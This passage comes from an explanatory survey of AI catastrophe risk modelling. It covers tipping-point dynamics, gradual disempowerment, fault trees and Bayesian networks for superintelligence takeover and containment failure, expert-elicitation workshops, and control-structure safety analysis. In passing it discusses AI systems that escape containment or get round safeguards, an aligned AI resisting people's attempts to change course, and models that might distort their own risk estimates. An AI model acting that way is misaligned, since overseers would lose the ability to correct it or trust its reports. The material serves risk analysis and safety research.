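| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
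| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The third column quantifies Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. As harm accumulates, society moves down the table, and the triggering event is a push that society could have absorbed earlier.

Nobody has fitted this equation, or any like it, to AI and society. No one knows how to measure x or a, whether a single number could represent either, or whether modern society has two stable states of this kind. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to later work and lists the lack of dynamic models among the main open problems. The equation shows that her mechanism is coherent, but not that it operates in practice.

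### Critical slowing down

The last column of the table suggests a warning sign, which researchers call critical slowing down. A small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, which approaches zero as stress approaches 0.385. Without stress, a disturbance halves in 0.35 units of time, but at a = 0.38 this takes about 3.7 units.

Slower recovery shows up in data even if nobody can measure the stress. Under a steady series of small random shocks, the variance of x is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so it grows about tenfold between the first and last rows. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, because shocks take longer to wear off. The correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 to 0.83.

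The warning fails when a large shock causes the collapse. In an unstressed society, any push greater than 1 leads to collapse, and recovery does not slow beforehand. The warning also fails if stress rises so quickly that analysts collect only a few measurements before the collapse. False alarms are also possible, because larger shocks increase variance even if society recovers from them as fast as before.

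Arnscheidt and colleagues note that such signals have often been more useful for explaining past tipping points than for predicting new ones. Selection bias can explain some of this. A researcher who examines only systems that collapsed will find rising variance in some of them by chance, and needs records of systems that survived to know how often variance rises without a collapse. For AI, infrequent measurement is also a problem. If public trust normally recovers from a scandal within weeks, an annual survey can't detect that recovery now takes twice as long.

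### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could also lose control without any trigger or collapse. As *Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarizes their argument, AI systems would outcompete people at more and more tasks, from paid work to making culture, and so displace them from the systems that run society.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic sequence in which AI becomes capable and widely used, people lose jobs that paid enough to live on, and eventually they can't afford basic necessities. Few people would want to prevent the first step, because it looks like success, so the paper concludes that much of the protection has to come later, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

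The state matters because it could correct the economy. A government that taxes wages and needs citizens as officials and soldiers has good reason to keep them healthy and content. If AI provides both the revenue and the work, the government has less reason to do so, even if elections continue. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is a speculative account, set around 2049, of elected representatives who approve the recommendations of AI systems they can't understand. In this scenario debate is still allowed, but nobody knows enough to contest the decisions.

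Culture shapes what people ask of politics and the economy. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the process. In its account, distorted values lead to bad politics, which leads to bad economic rules, and these speed up the adoption of AI, which distorts values further. This extends Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but there is little evidence for the extension. Its main precedent is the effect of social media algorithms on elections and trust, for which the paper cites a single work from 2014. Kilian uses the same precedent and says only that it is "widely believed" that social media contributed to the results of the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US elections.

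The argument is strongest when applied to the economy, the state and culture together. Normally, workers who lose their wages can vote for redistribution, and voters whom politicians ignore can organise and persuade others. If people lose influence over all three domains at about the same time, both remedies fail.

Much depends on whether people can keep control without contributing labour. Pensioners vote, own property and receive public services long after they stop working, which suggests that people can. But they live in societies that still need workers, and they benefit from institutions that grew up around that need. No state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its citizens' labour, taxes and military service at once.

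Studies of how people use AI now can test only a small part of this. *Who's in Charge?* concerns "situational" disempowerment, in which an exchange with a language model leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't their own. Deferring to the model doesn't count by itself, since good advice can leave a person better off. The paper separates these cases from the more permanent and pervasive loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Adding up individual cases wouldn't show that institutions had stopped responding to people.

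The catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes ends in a sudden transition, but human influence could instead shrink smoothly to almost nothing, possibly without a tipping point or critical slowing down. The loss would be hard to reverse because people would no longer hold the positions they needed to reverse it. Some writers still group the two ideas together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts both under gradual loss of control, and Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a planned AI safety textbook, list power concentration, mass unemployment and human "enfeeblement" as accumulative risks.

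### How the global system adds to the danger

Arnscheidt and colleagues approach AI catastrophe through the study of global catastrophes in general, using the death of at least 10% of humanity as a rough benchmark. Early research often listed hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, as if each were a separate risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues add three things that determine how much harm a hazard does. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard can harm the system it hits. Amplification makes the damage larger than the direct impact, as when one ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in trade. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change.

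They see vulnerability growing as the world becomes more interconnected, less diverse and more reliant on technology that no individual fully understands. To explain the first trend, they borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together steadies each one, but if any fall, they all do.

Suppose 100 separate ladders each have a 1% chance of falling. On average one falls, and the chance that all of them fall is practically zero. If they are tied together so that they all fall at once, and the chance of that is 0.1%, the average loss drops to a tenth of a ladder, but the chance of losing every ladder rises to one in a thousand. People who judge the system by its ordinary performance will see only the improvement.

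Companies and states can make everyone more vulnerable to catastrophe without intending to. Those that choose efficiency over spare capacity tend to do better in the short term, so competition favours that choice. Arnscheidt and colleagues think AI could contribute to such a catastrophe well before it matches human abilities, by destabilising economies and societies or by adding to biological and nuclear dangers.

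They don't offer a complete causal model, and they accept that treating the world as one system may obscure which companies and governments create most of the risk. They also doubt that the language of hazards suits harms that are slow or that trigger one another, which are the kind Kasirzadeh describes. For those harms, they suggest a model by Lawrence and colleagues, in which slow stresses weaken a system and a separate trigger pushes it into crisis. This has the same structure as raising a and then pushing x.

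### Rates, adaptation and evidence

Even if every causal link in these accounts is correct, whether the harms lead to collapse depends on how fast AI adds stress to society and how fast society repairs it, and none of the accounts estimates either rate. Suppose, in the tipping equation, that AI adds 0.03 to society's stress each year and society repairs 10% of the existing stress each year. Stress then levels off at 0.03/0.10 = 0.3, below the threshold of 0.385, and the harms can continue forever without a collapse. If society repairs only 5% a year, stress rises toward 0.6 and passes the threshold after about 20 years, even though the list of harms is the same.

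Kasirzadeh acknowledges that this work has not been done and recommends simulation with system dynamics, the method behind the World3 model of 1972. The speed of AI progress is another unstated rate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, observes that accounts of this type assume that AI progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A long pause would give repair time to catch up, and a sudden acceleration might mean the loss was no longer gradual.

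The objection that societies adapt is also a claim about the repair rate. US regulators changed the trading rules within months of the flash crash, and past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can reach all the others, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic supports her claim about how crises spread, but it is poor evidence for irreversible collapse because societies kept functioning and most of the disruption passed.

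Latent risk provides a better reply. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that survivors of a collapse might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations have burned most of the easily accessible fossil fuel, though survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis according to which a permanent collapse is possible but extremely improbable. If that is right, accumulation is more plausible as a route to catastrophe than to existential catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading.

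Institutions that adapt to urgent problems can also miss slow ones. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, governments keep rushing to rescue visibly collapsing industries while people's share in the economy shrinks without an emergency to draw attention to it. *What we're missing*, a forum post on structural risk, gives the example of William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who predicted that growth would falter when coal ran out. Growth continued on carbon fuels and led to climate change, which Jevons had not foreseen. Neither example shows that adaptation to AI will fail. Kilian thinks institutions can be "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's term for things that become stronger under stress. In the equation, this would mean that the repair rate rises with each crisis.

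The most serious objection is that nothing could show these accounts to be wrong. A decade of new harms would seem to confirm that stress is accumulating, and a calm decade would be compatible with hidden erosion. Kasirzadeh's chart of an accumulative catastrophe even includes temporary recoveries. She answers the related complaint that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring could track it. But monitoring can test the hypothesis only if someone states beforehand which readings would count against it. She also sees no inherent reason to consider accumulation less plausible than a decisive takeover. She may be right, but the decisive hypothesis is equally hard to test by waiting, so the comparison doesn't provide evidence for either.

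Researchers can test some parts of these accounts without a catastrophe. If AI is eroding resilience, then power grids, markets and public trust should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size as AI spreads through them, and failures in one should reach the others more often. Steady or shorter recovery times would count against the claim, at least for those systems. Researchers would need to choose the measures and the comparison period in advance, and to include places that adopted AI late, since recovery can slow for reasons unrelated to AI.

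## Fault trees and Bayesian networks

The accounts of accumulating harm explain how a society might collapse but don't include a probability of collapse. Safety engineers often need to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. They do this by splitting the disaster into smaller events, many of them common enough to measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this method for nuclear power stations in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), this study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

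A fault tree begins with the disaster, called the top event, and works back through its causes in layers. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must occur to produce the event above, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. For instance, a reactor core might melt if the main cooling fails AND the backup fails. The backup might fail through a stuck valve OR an operator's mistake. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works.

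*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies a branching tree of this sort to transformative AI, which arrives with probability p₁, takes over with probability p₂ if it arrives, and is misaligned with probability p₃ if it takes over. One route to catastrophe involves an aligned AI. Rapid growth under its control might cause severe climate change, and the AI might then resist when people want to change course. This route has probability p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄, where p₄ is the chance that an aligned takeover ends in disaster. If the four factors are given invented values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, the result is 1.7%. The multiplication is valid if the person supplying the numbers estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

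### Pathways to a superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. In the scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It makes itself far more intelligent than any human, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction. The catastrophe is the tree's top event. An AND gate below it joins two branches, so a superintelligence must gain this power and its actions must also be unsafe. Each branch requires three conditions.

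| Branch | Condition | Interventions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | none |
| Decisive advantage | someone creates a seed AI | research review boards |
| Decisive advantage | containment fails | review boards, human enhancement, confinement of the AI, enforcement by other AIs |
| Unsafe actions | human attempts to make its goals safe fail | encouragement of safety research |
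| Unsafe actions | the AI does not make its own goals safe | none |
| Unsafe actions | nothing deters it | none |

Since AND gates join all six conditions, preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. The interventions act on only three, but Barrett and Baum chose these links as examples and did not try to list them all.

The lower layers matter for judging an intervention because it can work well on one route and badly on another. A seed AI could be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else, so an OR gate joins these options. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND gate joins those steps. Review boards might stop a system modelled partly on the brain, since building one would probably take a large dedicated project. They would be less able to stop an intelligence that emerged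 from existing computer networks. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff, but not a fast one.

The tree's layers are categories connected by logical relations. Funding decisions, coding errors and an AI's goals can all appear at the same depth, so the layers don't separate scales or ranks of authority.

Choosing the wrong gate in a fault tree can distort the result more than a wrong probability. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail OR if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In their next sentence, the superintelligence gains its advantage if the takeoff succeeds AND nobody contains the result. If each barrier fails half the time, independently of the other, the OR gate gives a 75% chance of failure and the AND gate gives 25%. They seem to mean AND, since a superintelligence behind a working barrier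 has not gained control of anything.

Barrett and Baum deliberately leave two gates in their fault tree undecided. Developers might give a seed AI safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, or some other protection, but researchers disagree on whether one of these would be enough or all of them are necessary. It is also unclear whether measures before launch can replace measures during takeoff. Barrett and Baum mark both gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each combination of gates a probability. Suppose that each of the four protections fails half the time, that the measures during takeoff do too, and that all five are independent. Human attempts to make the AI safe then fail 3% of the time if any single measure is enough, and 97% of the time if all are necessary. The other two combinations give 47% and 53%.

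Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research. People can still use the tree to see which precursors to monitor and which disagreements affect the outcome.

### A small tree with a common cause

The following tree is a cut-down version of theirs with invented numbers. A catastrophe requires a seed AI, a failure of containment and a failure of goal safety. A seed AI arrives through a new design with probability 0.4 or through brain emulation with probability 0.1, which gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Each of the two safeguards fails with probability 0.2. If all these events are independent, the probability of the top event is

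0.46 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018.

Now suppose that a race between developers affects both safeguards. There is a race with probability 0.2, and during a race each safeguard fails with probability 0.8, compared with 0.05 otherwise. Each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But the probability that both fail is no longer 0.04:

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13.

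The probability of the top event rises to 0.46 × 0.13 = 0.060, more than three times the first estimate. An analyst who checked each input separately would have found no errors.

Assuming independence also distorts decisions about safeguards. Under that assumption, adding a third safeguard with the same failure rates cuts the estimate from 1.8% to 0.4%. When the model includes the race, the third safeguard cuts the estimate only from 6.0% to 4.7%, because whatever defeats the first two usually defeats the third. Spending money to slow the race might then reduce the risk more than spending it on another safeguard.

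Assuming independence when failures share a common cause understates the risk at an AND gate, where both safeguards must fail, but overstates it at an OR gate, where one failure is enough. If the two safeguards fed an OR gate, the probability of catastrophe would be 36% under independence and 27% with the common cause, since the failures would tend to happen in the same cases.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so two steps of an attack become easier together. Modelling every such link takes a lot of work, because going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45, and each pair may need its own estimate from experts who have little to base it on.

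### Updating a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network, a formal method developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, builds these dependencies into its structure. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first. No path along the arrows leads back to the node where it began, so the network is a directed acyclic graph.

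The race example needs three nodes, with one arrow from the race to containment and another from the race to goal safety. The probability of any combination is

P(race, containment, goals) = P(race) × P(containment | race) × P(goals | race).

Suppose we learn that containment has failed. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a race as 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.8. The probability that goal safety fails therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65. No arrow connects containment and goals, but the containment failure is evidence of a race, which makes a goal safety failure more likely. If we already knew that a race was under way, goal safety would fail with probability 0.8 whether or not containment had failed.

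| What analysts learn or do | Probability of a race | Probability that goal safety fails |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| they observe that containment failed | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| they observe that containment held | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| a regulator forces containment to hold | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last two rows differ because observing that containment holds is evidence that developers are not racing, while forcing it to hold does not affect whether they race. Pearl's later work provides rules for distinguishing observation from intervention. A regulator who confused the two would expect a containment rule to more than halve the rate of goal-safety failures, but in this example the rule would not change that rate.

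### Mapping the arguments about AI

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extends this approach to the whole debate about catastrophic AI. The project began with an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change someone's overall view. The MTAIR researchers reviewed the literature, consulted experts and arranged the cruxes in linked modules:

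- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence
- routes to high-level machine intelligence
- how capabilities might then advance, including sudden jumps and slower or distributed forms of progress
- whether machine learning will produce mesa-optimisers, systems that learn to pursue goals of their own
- how different kinds of safety research would affect these questions
- failure modes, including takeover and a more general loss of control.

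A disagreement in one module can affect the model's final outcome. For example, whether advanced AI will behave like an agent affects whether it would try to redesign itself. That, and whether such a redesign is feasible, affect the chance of a fast takeoff and therefore of a catastrophe.

The network can also separate disagreements about how AI works from disagreements about quantities. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from the project, contrasts the belief that AI will be aligned by default with the belief that vanishingly few possible systems are. These beliefs imply different network structures, and averaging them would describe a world that neither side believes in. But someone with 50% confidence in superintelligence by 2030 and someone with 90% confidence that it won't arrive before 2050 may disagree only about the date.

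MTAIR's map of the risks was far more complete than its quantitative estimates. Its software could accept probabilities and use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain value at random many times and records the spread of results. But the researchers first had to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same words. They developed a card exercise in which people grouped terms from AI safety and explained their groupings. At the time of the elicitation post, they had tested the methods only among themselves. They also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the possibility that the network had the wrong structure.

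An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node changes the probability of another, even if neither causes the other. A user can still update the network's probabilities after an observation, but can't rely on it to predict the effect of an intervention unless the relevant arrows happen to be causal.

A 2023 follow-up, *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, quantifies a narrower argument by Joseph Carlsmith. His argument runs in steps, from the development of AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position to misalignment, large-scale damage and a permanent catastrophe. Two experts may give the same step probabilities of 15% and 80%. The follow-up represents the spread between experts as a separate distribution, because the average of 47.5% is a view neither expert holds.

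A group of research fellows who discussed the follow-up with one of the modellers found problems with the steps themselves. The third step, that alignment is difficult, could be true in a world where careful developers had aligned systems and reckless ones did not. The aligned systems might then help with defence, so the probability of the next step would depend on facts the model did not separate. A later step required about a trillion dollars of damage, which does not fit a lawful takeover in which people gradually hand an AI system more power. The fellows also noted that the chain left out structural risks, and they wanted general reasons for doubting such arguments to count as much as the model's own estimate.

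One argument for building the model anyway is that a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara after decades of deadlock. This is good evidence that a model can focus an argument, but weaker evidence for AI, because the platforms existed and people could study the options for them. Building such a model is also slow. The *Preface* to a later project to automate this kind of modelling calls the MTAIR team's approach "arduously manual".

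### Bands in place of precise probabilities

Fault trees belong to a broader engineering practice called probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the likelihood of each accident sequence with the severity of its consequences. The practice became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a valve sticks, but no comparable records exist for AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore ask assessors for probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

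The assessors start from four kinds of "aspect" rather than a list of well-known dangers. These are the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its affordances (what its situation lets it do) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what harm could come from competence and what harm could come from incompetence. They trace pathways forwards from the system to society and backwards from a harm to what would make it possible. They then estimate likelihood and severity in bands and record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results in a report card. For example, to assess whether a system might gain unauthorised access to sensitive information, they would set out the possible attacks and use test results to judge how often such attacks succeed.

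The framework has levels of scale, running from the inside of a system to its interactions with other systems, then to its surroundings and finally to society. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the first and last levels to be the hardest to assess, because the internal workings of AI are difficult to interpret and its effects on society spread in complicated ways.

Probability bands avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when events form a chain. If each of three independent steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole sequence is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator whose limit was one in ten thousand could not tell whether the system met it. Bands based on test results may also be too low. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) can show that a dangerous ability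 exists, but not that it is absent.

### The workshop of 22 experts

By 2026, laws and codes in several places called on AI developers to assess severe risks but gave little detail on how. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on the problem with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and their paper compares two leading proposals.

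The first, by Murray and colleagues, starts with scenarios defined by an attacker, a target and a means of attack. It estimates how often attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Analysts set a baseline from historical data, then ask experts how they would revise each number given AI benchmark scores. They then use Monte Carlo simulation to turn the answers into a range for expected annual damage. In a companion study of cyberattacks, AI can increase the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the harm per success. Because these factors multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase the expected loss. With invented figures of 100 attackers, two attacks each per year, a 5% success rate and $1 million in damage per success, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Raising all four figures by half raises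 the loss to about $51 million.

The second proposal, by Jackson and other colleagues, uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network has nodes for both defences and attackers' abilities, so it can represent the balance between them. The number of probabilities a node requires doubles with each two-valued parent, so a node with ten such parents requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The network is better than the scenario method for deciding whether a threshold has been reached, while the scenario method is better for finding which step of an attack to block.

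Murray, Jackson and Wisakanto all helped to write the workshop paper that compares the two proposals, so the comparison is not independent of either one. The paper calls Wisakanto's framework "robust and defensible".

The experts did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, and groups that model the same scenario in different ways may struggle to compare their results. They also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A more detailed model can represent more of the causal process, but workshop participants doubted that the available data justified the detail and worried about false precision. Krys, one of the paper's co-authors, has defended detailed models in an online exchange. When a critic asked whether they were more accurate than showing experts an AI system's abilities and asking for the annual risk, Krys replied that experts in his group's workshops preferred narrower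 questions.

Better answers to small questions don't guarantee a better overall estimate. Krys recognises this and treats combining the estimates as a separate problem. If experts overestimate the probability of each step in a ten-step chain by 20%, the final figure is too high by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. If the errors are equally large but random and independent, many cancel out, and the typical error is a factor of about 1.8. A detailed model is therefore more reliable when different people, with different blind spots, estimate the different steps.

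Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to supply these estimates. Skilled general forecasters might help, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much a language model would assist with one technical step of an attack. Using language models in place of experts is cheap, and some studies have found their estimates close to human ones. But the workshop raised the concern that the models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves, and that a sufficiently capable one might have reasons to distort its answers. This problem did not arise in the simulated panel on German energy policy.

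Validation is the least developed area. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to help people avoid the events that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the model's parts individually. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers measure how much better novice hackers perform with access to an AI system. Analysts can test the model's estimate for that step by comparing it with the study's result before adding the new data. They can also vary the inputs to see whether the conclusions hold, which can expose a fragile model, though a model with stable conclusions may still be wrong.

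The paper covers catastrophic misuse, both in cyberspace and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some kinds of loss of control. It excludes job losses and algorithmic bias, and it does not try to answer the questions it raises. Most of the economic and political processes in structural and accumulative accounts therefore still have no quantitative model of this type.

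### Feedback and unforeseen failures

Critics of trees and acyclic networks usually object that they omit feedback loops and failures nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues accept that a standard Bayesian network cannot represent feedback directly, but mention that giving each variable a separate node for each period can remedy this. The network can then show a race this year lowering safety standards, and lower standards encouraging a race next year, without any arrow pointing backwards in time.

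Another invented example shows that this works. Suppose that laboratories cut standards with probability 0.8 in a race and 0.2 otherwise, and that a race follows the next year with probability 0.9 if they cut standards and 0.1 if they don't. After a race year, the probability of another is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and after a calm year it is 0.26. If the probability of a race starts at 20%, it rises to 36%, 43% and 47% over the next three years and levels off at 50%. A network for a single year would have left it at 20%.

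However, each period has to be shorter than the time the feedback loop takes. Yearly periods would miss a cascade like the flash crash of 2010, and modelling half an hour second by second would take 1,800 copies of the network. If the probabilities stay the same, the copies can share them. But AI capabilities and defences change from month to month, so modellers would need new estimates for many of the copies, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this adds substantially to the uncertainty. As alternatives, they propose rebuilding a static model frequently or simulating the actors directly.

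Using several models side by side addresses a different weakness, which is that any one model's structure may be wrong. If models built on different assumptions agree, confidence should rise, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage yet rank three interventions in the same order, and a government may need only that ranking. Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models that have predicted well. The comparison only partly holds, because forecasters can check the weather every day, while models of AI catastrophe have no track record for calculating weights. Models that draw on the same literature may also agree because they all omit the same thing.

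Omissions are harder to repair than missing loops. Barrett and Baum add an "other" node in many places, which reminds users that the list is incomplete, but someone has to assign it a probability. If the known routes to an event total 5% and "other" gets 10%, most of the estimate is a guess about routes nobody has imagined. Leaving "other" at zero produces a lower bound. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods give only lower bounds, which are useful for comparing interventions but poorly suited to declaring a system safe. Even these comparisons can mislead, because an intervention that blocks every listed route may do nothing about an unlisted one.

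Gaps in a fault tree are a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. Unlike a reactor valve, an AI system pursuing a goal may find a way around its safeguards that its designers missed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Barrett and Baum argued earlier that familiar methods still apply, since a superintelligence catastrophe also consists of events and conditions that involve people and technology. Their argument justifies building a fault tree, but it gives no reason to think the tree is complete.

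The workshop's most practical answer is to keep a register of each model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and the confidence it deserves. Modellers would review the affected assumptions whenever a more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result appeared, rather than on a fixed date. For example, if a model treats two safeguards as independent, the register would include that assumption, and an incident that defeated both would show which estimate to change first. But modellers can only register assumptions that someone has noticed, so the register is more useful for keeping known assumptions up to date than for revealing failures that nobody has considered.

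## Control structures from legislature to machine

A register of assumptions helps only if someone finds out when an assumption fails and has the authority to respond. Some safety researchers therefore model a hazardous system as a control structure, a diagram arranged by level of authority that shows who constrains whom and what information flows back.

### Rasmussen's ladder

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a hierarchy of six levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the hazardous work itself. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down the hierarchy, and people at each level have to interpret them for local conditions. Work logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up. Rasmussen began by designing control systems for industrial plants in Denmark. Over several decades, he turned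 to higher levels as he found causes of accidents among operators, then managers, then legislators.

A different discipline studies each level, from engineering at the bottom to law and political science at the top. Rasmussen argued that combining the disciplines' models would not describe the whole system, because people adapt to safety measures in ways the designers did not predict. For instance, if engineers widen the margin between normal work and an accident, workers are likely to use up some of the extra margin.

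One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes equipment that added weight, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, time pressure from managers and a change of docking procedure after the ship moved to another route. People in different departments and companies made these decisions, mostly to save time or money, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. He thought this was typical. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for easier ways to work, so practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe. Where there are several layers of protection, neglecting one has no visible effect, so nobody notices the drift.

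The levels also change at different speeds. Rasmussen cites an estimate that US regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to develop adequate detailed rules. At that pace, a rule begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would be ready between 2028 and 2032. One response to this delay was to give employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards and leave the details to companies. Companies know their own work better than a legislature does, but regulators then depend more on what companies report. Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," so poor company reports would limit how well regulators can control hazards.

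### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a general theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident occurs because controllers fail to enforce a constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. This can happen because a part breaks or because parts that all work as designed interact badly.

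In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw with software that blocked the thrust reversers until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, so that pilots could not use them in flight. According to Thomas (2018), the software relied on the weight on the landing gear (6.3 tons on each main strut) and the speed of the wheels (72 knots). A crosswind caused the aircraft to touch down on one side first, and its wheels skidded on the wet runway. The software did exactly what its designers had specified, and the reversers did not deploy for nine seconds. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

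STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis based on STAMP. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint. For a nuclear power station, deaths are a loss and a release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind direction is neither, since it is part of the surroundings.
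2. They draw the control structure.
3. They examine each control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They look for scenarios that explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why people or machines would not carry out a safe command properly.

The fourth step often depends on the controller's process model, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls. In Warsaw, the software still classed the aircraft as airborne. A regulator can also be wrong about a company, and STPA treats both errors the same way.

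### A hospital that follows every rule

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. A legislature has created a regulator for medical AI, the regulator approves the system, and the developer supplies it to the hospital. The loss is an avoidable death, and the hazard is that an urgent patient waits without anyone knowing the case is urgent.

During the trial, the system ranked 5% of urgent patients too low, but nurses re-examined everyone in the waiting room each hour and caught 90% of these errors. The hospital sees 600 urgent patients a month, so the system ranks 30 too low, and the nurses catch 27 of these errors and miss 3. The regulator accepts this result. A year later, managers are short of nurses and trust the system, so they lengthen the interval between checks to four hours, which no rule forbids. The nurses now catch only 40% of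 the errors in time, which means they catch 12 a month and miss 18.

The system makes the same number of errors as before, and the nurses follow their rota. The law requires hospitals to report malfunctions, but there are none. The developer receives a monthly count of how often nurses correct a ranking, and when the count falls from 27 to 12, its staff conclude that the system has improved.

The hospital reviews deaths every six months and eventually finds the problem. The regulator takes another six months to confirm it and order hourly checks. By then, the hospital has missed 15 additional patients a month for a year, or 180 in total. If hospitals had to report the interval between checks every month, the regulator might have acted within two months, when the total was 30.

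Thomas (2013) lists four kinds of unsafe control action, and all of them can occur in this case.

| Kind of unsafe control action | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| a controller does not give a command that safety requires | the regulator approves the system without requiring hourly checks |
| a controller gives an unsafe command | hospital managers lengthen the interval to four hours |
| a controller gives a potentially safe command too early or too late | the regulator orders hourly checks after a year |
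| a controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long | the legislature ends funding for inspections because nobody has reported a malfunction |

A fault tree could represent the same hazard with an AND gate. The chance that an urgent patient is missed is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% before the change and 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% after it. But the analyst would have to know that the nurses' failure rate had risen from 0.1 to 0.6. An analyst using a control structure asks who would learn of such a change, and how soon.

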